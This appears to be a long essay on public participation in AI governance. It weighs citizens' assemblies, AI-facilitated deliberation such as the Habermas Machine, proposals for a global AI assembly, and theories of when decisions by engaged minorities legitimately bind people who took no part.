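Public bodies and civic groups have also become more active. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, Washington, and a series of panels in Utah. Kris Rose, who used to work on Meta's forums, thinks such efforts can improve policy and rebuild trust. It would be easier to judge whether they do if more of them came with a commitment from someone in power.

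### Letting a machine run the discussion

Facilitators and note-takers are a large part of an assembly's cost, and in Taiwan software did much of their work. In "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested a system that goes further. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

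Five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age. The system drafts several statements meant to express the group's view, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the one with the highest predicted ranking overall. Members criticise this statement, the system drafts revised versions, and the members vote on them.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and the share of people on the same side of a question rose by about eight percentage points. The system gave dissenters' criticisms more weight in its revised statements than was proportional to the number of dissenters, although the researchers had feared it would favor the majority.

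The human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to write well, so the experiment does not show that the system would outperform a professional mediator. The system's users also never spoke to one another, and someone who reads a fair summary of an opposing view learns less than someone who can question a person who holds it. People can also agree on a statement because it is vague. Everyone would probably accept that "AI companies should take reasonable precautions", but that would not settle which precautions to require.

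Whoever supplies the model also gains influence over the result. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any of those societies. She suggests having several models debate, which would leave a record of the positions they dropped, but concedes that a few companies would still control them all. For an assembly about those same companies, it would be safer to publish every member's original comments so that anyone could check a summary against them.

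Taiwan's organisers used AI only to facilitate. Tang says members had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go further. This keeps AI from generating a consensus that members never reached. The rule may also filter out unusual objections, because someone with a view shared by one person in ten will typically be alone at the table.

Some projects drop human discussion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes Habermolt, a system built in Singapore that gives each user an agent to argue online on their behalf. Users can correct what their agent said. The tool is ingenious, but people who let software deliberate for them learn little from the deliberation, and Habermolt has the same problems as other AI proxies.

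### Whoever sets the question

Parliament had already set the 2050 net zero target in law, so it was reasonable to ask the British climate assembly only how to reach it. Most of the important questions about AI are still open, so whoever commissions an assembly gains a great deal of power by choosing its question. Participants in the company forums were asked how AI agents should behave, but not whether companies should release them yet.

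*Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, by demnext, summarises a speech by Claudia Chwalisz, who heads DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies. She called the AI companies' experiments promising, but pointed out that the companies set the agenda, that the public's input isn't binding, and that some exercises excluded people who knew nothing about AI. Excluding them makes the discussion easier to run, but it also removes many of the people whose disengagement is the problem.

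Experts can narrow an assembly's choices even if the question is open. CAST's *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), a briefing from a British research centre on climate and society, criticises assemblies for treating climate change as a technical problem that experts explain to members. Technocratic capture would enter an assembly on AI in the same way. If all the speakers believed that nobody could stop AI, members would be left discussing how to adapt to it, as Blumenthal's Senate hearings did. An American proposal in Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* would have a representative council of 100 people choose among constitutions for AI models. The council would first have three months of training on material compiled by AI experts in government and industry.

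Climate Assembly UK had a better safeguard. Four expert leads planned the evidence, but an advisory panel commented on every part of the plan and could suggest other speakers. The panel included Greenpeace, the Confederation of British Industry, trade unions and the free-market Adam Smith Institute. The organisers published the panel's minutes, all the briefings and videos of the speakers. At the end, 78% of assembly members agreed that the information had been fair and balanced, 6% disagreed and the rest were unsure. The opposing groups on the panel are stronger evidence of balance than this survey, because members can't easily notice an argument that nobody presented.

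The German-speaking community of eastern Belgium has gone furthest in letting citizens, rather than officials, set the agenda. Since 2019 it has had a permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot from people who have already served in an assembly. The council picks the subjects for new assemblies and follows up on their recommendations, and the regional parliament must give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. The region has only about 80,000 people, but the design doesn't depend on its size.

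Lobbyists might also approach members directly. If 150 people were about to approve a rule by 82 to 68, changing eight votes would defeat it, and eight bribes would be cheap for a company facing hundreds of millions of dollars in costs. Assemblies have some protection because members don't need campaign donations, they serve briefly, and a lobbyist may not know who they are. The British assembly let its members decide whether to reveal their identities. The proposed American council would be more exposed because its members would serve for two years. A secret ballot helps however long members serve, because a briber can't tell how they voted.

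### Advice that nobody has to follow

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, whose 150 members were chosen by lot, delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He rejected three of them within days, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends.

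Counts of how many of the other 146 proposals the government adopted differ, depending on whether they include partial adoption. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had taken up only about 10% of the proposals as the members wrote them. Ministers included proposals they had adopted in part, and put the total at around a hundred, or two-thirds. For example, the convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, and the law that followed set the limit at two and a half, which could be counted as either adoption or refusal. In February 2021 the members rated the government's use of their proposals at 3.3 out of 10 on average.

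Even the low count, fifteen new climate measures, is more than most campaign groups achieve in a year, and an elected parliament should be free to reject some advice. The problem was that Macron had no power to guarantee what he promised, since parliament had never agreed to it. He also faced few consequences for breaking the promise.

Ireland has held referendums on recommendations from its assemblies. A convention of 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. People who had ignored the assemblies still got to decide, and the referendum campaigns gave them a reason to pay attention.

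Irish voters sometimes reject what an assembly proposes. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73% voted against a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, though the same convention had supported both changes. In March 2024 they defeated two amendments on family and care that came from an assembly on gender equality. The government had changed that assembly's wording, so it is hard to tell whether voters were rejecting the assembly's proposals or the government's version of them. Irish governments also choose which recommendations to put to a vote, and have not acted on many of them.

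Most AI rules require ordinary laws rather than constitutional change, and few countries hold referendums on ordinary laws. American states with ballot measures could try the Irish method. The votes on data centres in November 2026 show that people will turn out and take a position once a question about AI is on the ballot.

#### Participation that leaves a record and changes nothing

Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that there is a more basic problem than broken promises, which they call the "legibility trap". They analysed 22 documents about the use of AI by public bodies in three American places and concluded that officials record the kinds of public input that are easy to process, such as how many meetings they held, and lose the kinds that would constrain them.

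Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score the risk that a child in a reported family is being maltreated. The county said it had prioritized community engagement and mentioned six meetings, but the participants were mainly staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge. Families whose data the algorithm uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents, which also omit the objection that the algorithm treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting.

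Detroit police bought facial recognition software in 2017 without public input. Residents could speak in 2020, when the city council considered extending the contract. One of them, the organiser Tawana Petty, said the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and one member explained that victims of crime wanted every available tool. A 2021 ordinance required a hearing and a vote before the city acquired new surveillance technology, but it exempted emergencies, which the police could define.

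Oakland, California, did better. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a citizens' privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four features: a legal power to refuse that existed before any particular dispute, a body outside the police department, a burden of proof on the department, and annual reports. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents the commission had requested.

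None of these cases was a citizens' assembly, and three cases chosen to illustrate a theory cannot show how common the trap is. Pandey and Saxena also seem too quick to treat losing as being filtered out. The Detroit council member heard the opponents and gave a reason for voting the other way, though it was a poor answer to what Petty had said. The four features are still a useful checklist for assemblies. France's convention had a president's promise instead of a legal power. The company forums have none of the four features, while eastern Belgium has at least a body outside the government and a duty to give reasons.

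### An assembly for the whole world

A coalition wants to give citizens a place in global AI governance by adding a "citizens' track" to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) describes the proposal as modelled on a similar track for climate, launched at the COP30 summit in 2025.

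According to Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the coalition asks governments and the UN to create "docking points", places in the official programme where negotiators would have to consider the conclusions of assemblies around the world. It asks foundations to pay for local assemblies and for the staff to connect them. By September, Citizens' Track on AI had an interim secretariat and was holding workshops to design a toolkit for local groups. The engaged minority is doing most of this work. Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* counted 180 people at a meeting in Geneva that helped to design the track, 70 of them from civil society and 19 from governments. The next UN dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and a docking point there would be a modest but real achievement.

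In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed something much more ambitious, a global assembly that would be independent of AI companies and national governments and would help set the pace of advanced AI. They argue that companies and countries are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to catch a hare, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so each hunter will stay without being forced if he believes the others will too.

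Suppose an AI company gets 10 points if every developer slows down, 6 if it races, and none if it slows down while another developer races. It should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all the others will. If it has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep their word, that chance is about 66%, and the company slows down. If each is only 85% likely to, the chance falls to about 52%, and the company races. A small loss of trust can therefore break an agreement that everybody wanted, which is why Landemore and Tang want the assembly as a witness alongside the outside evaluators.

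The argument fails if a company prefers to race even when its rivals have stopped. Suppose racing alone is worth 12 if it goes well and −20 if it ends in catastrophe. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% values racing at 8.8 and prefers to slow down with the others. A company that puts it at 2% values racing at about 11.4 and will break the agreement even if it trusts the others to keep it. The second company is in a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty would hold it back. So whether this is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous each developer thinks AI is, and developers disagree about that. Evidence of danger might help sustain an agreement more than a credible witness would.

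#### Who would convene it, obey it and pay for it

In her August essay, Landemore calls the UN the natural convener of a global assembly, an idea that goes back at least to *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). But the UN's members are national governments, so it would be hard to keep the assembly independent of them. The draw would cause other problems, because an assembly of 1,000 that represented the world's population would have about 170 members from China and 40 from the United States. American officials would probably refuse to let such a body judge American companies. Chinese members might be afraid to contradict their government, and no organiser could protect them once they went home.

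No one would have to obey the assembly. Landemore compares the document she hopes for with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring. She adds that countries refusing to take part might lose access to joint research or supplies of chips. That could worry a middle-sized country, but it would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and whose president, Donald Trump, already opposes a slowdown. The Declaration also took decades to gain its influence, and Landemore thinks there may be only a few years to act.

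She therefore suggests starting with a quick consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots, which already reach hundreds of millions of people. Online discussions between people would follow, and then national assemblies and a global one if time allowed. She admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy. It would also rely on AI companies to collect and summarise the public's opinion of them, which is hard to reconcile with the independence she and Tang asked for a month later.

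Money is the smallest obstacle to a global assembly. The British climate assembly cost about £560,000, or £5,200 per member. Parliament paid only £120,000 of it, and two foundations paid the rest but had no say in how the assembly ran. If a global assembly of 1,000 people cost ten times as much per member, because of flights and interpreters, it would cost around £52 million. Any large AI company could afford that, but an assembly funded by one company would not reassure the others. It would be better to fund it through a levy on all developers, or through a group of foundations without investments in AI.

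A national assembly could do part of this work without waiting for the United States and China to agree. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests convening people before an emergency to set the limits within which officials may act. Members could decide which test results should stop the release of a model, and legislators could put the answer into law. Ordinary people can judge how much risk they would accept for a given benefit, as long as experts tell them honestly what the tests measure. Assemblies are slow, and the British one took about 15 months from announcement to report, but an agency could apply a limit that was already set within days. After 15 months, a limit might no longer fit the models it was meant for, so members would have to meet again every year or so to revise it.

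## Whether people who took no part are bound by the result

Suppose a citizens' assembly recommends that no company may release an AI model that fails a certain safety test, and legislators turn this into law. A man with a rare disease then waits an extra year for a drug that the delayed model might have helped find. He was never invited to the assembly and never heard of it, but the law still applies to him.

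Whether a decision should bind people who took no part is a question of legitimacy, a word with two meanings. Political theorists usually mean that a decision rightfully binds people, while survey researchers usually mean that people accept it. A decision can be legitimate in one sense but not the other, since people sometimes reject a fair decision because they lost, or put up with an unfair one because nobody told them about it. Both kinds of legitimacy are easier to achieve if the people who take part want roughly what everyone else wants.

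### Who the engaged are

Politically active Americans have long been richer and better educated than the rest. In *Unequal Political Voice in the New American Gilded Age*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, the political scientists Kay Lehman Schlozman, Henry Brady and Sidney Verba divide the population into fifths by social and economic status. In four surveys between 1960 and 2008, the share who did something political besides voting rose steeply from the bottom fifth to the top. Voting is more equal, but from 1952 to 2012 turnout in presidential elections stayed near 90% in the top fifth and ranged from 40% to just over 60% in the bottom fifth.

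An AI campaign that grows through its supporters' friends may get bigger without becoming more representative, because recruiters approach people who are likely to agree and to be useful. Schlozman, Verba and Brady (2013), in *Unequal Citizen Voice and the Broken Promise of American Democracy*, report that Americans in the top fifth by income gave 60% of the political money donated in response to requests, but only a third of the money donated unprompted.

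In "Citizen Activity: Who Participates? What Do They Say?" (1993), the same three political scientists and Norman Nie found that active and inactive Americans gave similar answers to survey questions about policy. The two groups had different needs, though, and officials heard less from people who depended on government benefits.

People who take part can also hold sharply different opinions from those who don't when a decision threatens particular people. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) recorded who spoke about new housing at planning and zoning meetings in 97 towns and cities around Boston. The speakers they could match to the voter register were about eight years older than other voters, and 43% were women, compared with 51% of other voters. In Arlington, where they also checked property records, renters made up 39% of the town but 22% of the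 speakers. Of all comments, 63% opposed the housing and about 15% supported it. Yet 56% of voters in these places had backed a state law on affordable housing in a 2010 referendum.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because people can favour housing in general and still object to a block of flats next door. But the speakers' age and sex did not predict whether they opposed a project, so a meeting with a more representative mix of ages and sexes would probably have been just as hostile. People came because they had something to lose. A hearing on a data centre could be similar, since neighbours who expect noise have a strong reason to attend, while people elsewhere who would get slightly cheaper computing do not.

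Making meetings easier to attend may not do much to make the people who speak more representative. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 Californian cities. About one registered voter in a thousand spoke in a given year, and 62% of speakers were non-Hispanic white, compared with 46% of other voters. When cities ended remote comment by video or telephone after the pandemic, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change, except perhaps in age. This suggests that remote access had mostly brought in more of the same kinds of people.

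An engaged group can also stop representing its own members. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels studied socialist parties and trade unions, which were supposed to be egalitarian, and concluded that a few leaders end up running any large organisation. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy". He argued that leaders acquire skills and information that ordinary members lack, that members are glad to leave the work to them, and that the leaders come to care more about preserving the organisation than about its original aims.

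Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested the law on 683 large wikis, websites that volunteers write together and anyone can join. As a wiki grew, it became less likely to appoint new administrators, with 19% lower odds when it had about 2.7 times as many contributors. Existing administrators did more of the administrative work and undid more edits by experienced contributors. Some of those edits may have deserved to be undone, and some wikis stayed fairly democratic, so the law looks more like a tendency than a strict rule.

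The best-known exception is an American printers' union, the International Typographical Union. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset and colleagues, describes how two rival parties inside the union regularly replaced each other in office. Many AI watchdogs are charities whose boards choose their own successors, so their supporters cannot vote them out.

Nobody appears to have taken a census of the people active in AI policy. Industry employed most of the AI lobbyists in Washington in 2023, and Ter-Minassian (2025) writes in *Democratizing AI Governance* that civil society remained largely outside the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Industry's critics are not typical citizens either. Many of the staff and donors in AI safety come from the effective altruism movement. In a 2020 survey of the movement by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, about seven in ten respondents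 were men and three-quarters were white.

Including more people can also mean admitting some whom the others find offensive. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, quotes DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman on an outside ethics board that Google appointed after two years of preparation. One member was the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose past remarks Suleyman described as transphobic and homophobic. Campaigners pressed the other members to resign, and the board collapsed within about a week. The campaigners had serious objections to her, but Suleyman put the share of Americans who oppose gay marriage at over 30%, and a board that resembled the public would include some of them.

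### When silence counts as consent

If the people who take part differ from everyone else, they need some basis other than being representative to decide for the rest. One possibility is that people who had a chance to object and said nothing have agreed.

The philosopher A. John Simmons explained when silence counts as consent in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). In his example, a chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections, and hears none. The members have consented because they all heard the question, knew that silence would count as agreement, had time to object, could do so easily, and would not have suffered badly for it.

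Colombia's rushed and barely advertised consultation on AI failed this test. Facebook's 2012 vote came closer to passing, because the company announced beforehand how it would treat a low turnout. But many of the users who stayed silent may never have noticed the vote, in which case they couldn't have consented to it.

Even well-informed people may stay silent because they expect officials to ignore them, and silence for that reason isn't agreement to the result. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 48.7% said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. The participants came from an online survey panel and two-thirds were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population. But the figure fits the OECD's finding that people complain more about officials who don't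 care than about lack of time.

It therefore seems reasonable to treat silence as consent on small matters that everyone affected has heard about, such as the date of a hearing, but not on something as serious as how much risk of a catastrophe companies may impose on the public.

### People who would rather leave it to others

Perhaps most people want somebody else to decide. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that Americans don't want a larger part in politics. They want democracy to be there when they need it, but otherwise out of sight. They dislike political argument and see little need for it, because they think most people agree about what the country needs. In a 1998 survey, 86% agreed that officials would help the country more if they stopped talking and took action, and about three in ten thought government would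 run better if it left decisions to unelected experts.

Michael Neblo and colleagues disputed this in "Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?" (2010). They asked Americans about taking part in a serious discussion of policy and found that many more were interested than Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's account implied. Interest was also higher among groups that usually take less part in party politics, including younger and poorer people. They concluded that many people avoid politics because they dislike how it works now.

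Few of the people invited to Climate Assembly UK volunteered, but it required six weekends, so declining doesn't prove that someone wants no say. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, only 8.4% chose having other people make community decisions on their behalf and 3.7% chose having an AI do it, while about half wanted an AI to explain the issues so that they could decide for themselves. That last option sounds pleasant and was easy to choose, so the result probably overstates how much work respondents would do.

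Even if Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right, their respondents wanted to hand decisions to people with nothing to gain from the outcome. That preference does not authorize a lobbyist, who does stand to gain, or a campaigner whom nobody chose, to decide for them.

### Rule by the knowledgeable

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argued that ignorant voters wrong the people they help to govern. A jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence treats him unjustly, even if he is guilty. Brennan thinks the same is true of an electorate that chooses a government without knowing the basic facts. He therefore defends "epistocracy", which gives more political power to people with more knowledge, for instance by requiring voters to pass a test.

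This would be a poor defence of an engaged minority. Brennan thinks many people who follow politics closely are "hooligans", who know a lot but ignore evidence against their own side. A campaigner who has spent ten years warning about AI, or a lobbyist who has spent as long praising it, might pass a factual test and still judge badly.

One standard reply is that those who pass the test would be richer and whiter than the public, and might put their own interests first. Brennan would therefore let everyone vote, but also give everyone a quiz and record their income, race and other traits. Statisticians would then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had scored full marks. Like the quotas for an assembly, this method can correct only for recorded traits. It also lets whoever writes the quiz influence the result.

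The philosopher David Estlund sums up a different reply in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Someone may know more than her neighbours without having any right to command them, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

Ter-Minassian, who favours a mixture of experts and public participation, mentions pandemic lockdowns as a case in which expertise had to override public opinion. But epidemiologists could estimate only how many infections a lockdown would prevent, not how many months of missed school that would justify, and elected governments usually made the final decision.

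### Strangers chosen by lot

An assembly chosen by lot can more plausibly claim to share the public's values, because its members resemble the public. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore argues that such a body can represent people outside it at least as democratically as an elected parliament does. Everyone has an equal chance of serving, and the members include cleaners and carers, who seldom get into parliament.

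The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that letting such a body decide would require "blind deference" from everyone else. Suppose 40% of the public and 40% of an assembly's members initially want a licence for powerful AI models. After meeting for four weekends, 70% of the members want one. The weekends would have achieved little without such a change, but it means the members no longer think like the people they are supposed to resemble. A voter who still opposes the licence cannot know whether she would have joined the 70% or the 30%. She didn't choose the members and can't remove them, so Lafont says she would be deferring to strangers.

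Lafont would still use assemblies to start a public argument, for instance by showing that informed citizens disagree with a law. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* is more critical, and argues that assemblies can serve the authorities and sideline citizens' own right to demand reasons from those authorities.

Landemore replies that voters already defer to elected legislators, most of whom they had no part in choosing and whose decisions they rarely keep track of. She would also require a majority of the public to approve the system first, and would let people outside the assembly submit ideas, read its reasoning and demand a referendum. These safeguards answer much of Lafont's objection, but largely by denying the assembly the final say.

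Disengagement is a problem for both Landemore and Lafont. Landemore's safeguards protect an outsider only if somebody uses them. Lafont wants citizens to persuade one another before a law binds them, which takes far more attention than most people give to AI. Her objection to a binding assembly is convincing, but it applies nearly as well to a parliament whose voters don't know what it has done about AI.

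### The power to object

The philosopher Philip Pettit requires less of the public. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argues that power dominates people when they have no control over how others use it. Elections give them some control, and so does the continuing ability to challenge decisions through courts, ombudsmen and protest. If these work well, someone who dislikes a decision can think of it as bad luck, not as the work of people who could do whatever they liked to him.

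Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, draw on Pettit to name three requirements for the public to be able to challenge AI companies: people must be able to organise, power must be divided so that an objector has someone else to turn to, and objectors need information that doesn't come only from the company. Company-run forums tend to lack all three. Cohen and Suzor also allow for challenges outside official channels, and mention activists in San Francisco who disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

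A standing power to object suits a disengaged public because a single complainant can use it on everyone's behalf. Schrems's complaint got Safe Harbour struck down for millions of people who had never heard of it. The power can also protect a minority from an engaged majority. Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic voting on whether its Muslims may build a mosque. If the Muslims had no right to challenge the result, they could well be stopped from building it.

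But the inequalities that affect who speaks at meetings probably affect who complains too. The right to object does little for people who can't see the harm, such as the rejected loan applicant, unless a regulator or charity can act without waiting for them to complain.

### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks calls for more public participation in AI are mistaken. Himmelreich (2023), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

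- It rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy.
- It duplicates existing forms of government.
- It uses so many resources that it causes injustice.
- It is morally short-sighted, because the public overlooks some moral problems and creates others.
- It is the wrong kind of response, in theory and in practice.

According to the Odyssean Institute, a group that designs deliberative processes, Himmelreich would prefer to make existing administration more democratic.

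The objection about resources looks strong given who turns up at meetings. If every AI product needed a public hearing, people with free evenings would gain influence over people who work nights. The worry about moral judgment also has some support. The Odyssean Institute notes that the public principles collected for Anthropic's experiment included "AI should be more convenient", and blames the organisers for giving participants too little background.

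His first two objections depend on the case. Nobody has to use a particular chatbot, so there is little need for a vote on its tone. But a person can't opt out of a police force's facial recognition, or of the danger from a model that helps someone build a weapon. Existing bodies also leave gaps, since American companies generally don't need permission to release a model.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, defend participation because it affects how people relate to one another. They cite evidence that people care how decision-makers treat them, and the philosopher Iris Marion Young's view that injustice consists mainly of domination and oppression. On both grounds, they call for fair procedures. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, concede that democratising AI may have drawbacks,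 but describe eight common arguments against it as misconceptions.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. A fair procedure doesn't have to involve everyone, and an agency that publishes its reasons and hears appeals could give Wielinga and Buijsman much of what they want while also meeting Himmelreich's wish for better administration.

### What people who stayed out accept

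Survey experiments can show what makes people readier to accept a decision, though not whether it rightfully binds them. For *Scaling Up?* (2022), Germann, Marien and Muradova asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay every adult €200 a week, replacing most other benefits and raising taxes. Each then read an invented story in which the final decision went against their view. The researchers randomly varied whether a citizens' assembly had taken part, what it had recommended, and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision.

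Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result. If parliament decided without an assembly, fairness averaged about 4.8 and acceptance about 5.6. The table shows how much each change added to these averages. The asterisk marks an effect that could be due to chance.

| Change to the story | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly recommended the decision | +0.96 | +0.58 |
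| An assembly recommended the opposite and lost | +0.45 | +0.14* |
| A referendum decided instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

People minded losing less when an assembly had also decided against them. When the assembly had sided with them but been overruled, they thought the process slightly fairer than one without an assembly, but they were not clearly more willing to accept the result. It made no significant difference whether politicians or voters had overruled the assembly. The benefits were mainly among people with little trust in politicians, which is encouraging. However, the sample had too few people with little education or interest in politics, who are the most likely to ignore AI governance, and the Irish are unusually familiar with assemblies.

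Other experiments are less favourable to assemblies. *Mini-Publics, Lack of Representativeness and Legitimacy Beliefs* cites a 2023 study by van Dijk and Lefevere in which the gain could turn into a loss when nobody carried out the recommendations. This suggests Macron might have done better to hold no convention than to hold one and reject much of its advice. Jacobs and Kaufmann, in *The right kind of participation?*, found that people thought a process with an assembly was more legitimate than one with no participation, but no more legitimate than one open to any volunteer.

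Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?*, showed 2,039 German residents six pairs of imaginary citizen forums and asked which forum in each pair they preferred. The forums differed at random in nine features, including size, subject and powers. Respondents preferred large forums, random selection of members and clear majorities. A forum that made binding decisions was about 2.5 percentage points less likely to win support than one that gave advice. A forum that reached the conclusion the respondent already favoured was about 6.5 points more likely to win support.

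Random selection may have mattered to the German respondents, but not to Jacobs and Kaufmann's, because the Germans compared forums side by side and had just watched a video explaining them. Someone who reads one news story about an assembly may not notice how its members were chosen.

People who were dissatisfied with democracy objected less to binding forums than satisfied people did, but were mostly indifferent to them. Those who wanted "stealth" democracy rated forums slightly higher than others did, at 4.37 out of 7 against 4.18. Of the four subjects tested, respondents were least keen to have forums handle cryptocurrency. This is discouraging for AI, because cryptocurrency was a technical subject that few people cared about.

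### What each group may decide for the rest

Campaigners have the weakest claim to decide for anyone, since they choose themselves and often differ from the public. They don't need much of a claim to publish a leaked document or file a complaint, because a judge or legislator then makes the decision. But they need a stronger one to bargain. For example, a safety group that accepts a federal override of state AI laws in return for audits gives up protections that belong to people who never asked it to negotiate. Legislators can legitimately make that trade because voters can remove them for it.

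Campaigners can also claim more support than they have. Masley complains that opponents of data centres say "No one is asking for these" when many people use AI every day. Those users don't have to accept the opponents as their spokesmen, any more than the opponents have to accept an AI company as theirs.

There is good reason to believe experts about what their tests show if others can check the tests, but that doesn't give experts the right to choose how much danger the public should live with. An assembly has a better claim to advise on that, because its members at least start with the public's mix of values. The German respondents preferred advice to binding decisions by a small margin, which is consistent with Lafont's argument.

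Pettit's standard is easiest to meet when a mistake can be undone. The man waiting for a drug could ask a court or his representative to change the testing rule, and he might succeed even though he ignored the assembly that proposed it. A decision to let a company publish a dangerous model's weights can't be undone this way, so it would need much stronger approval beforehand, from legislators who vote on the record.
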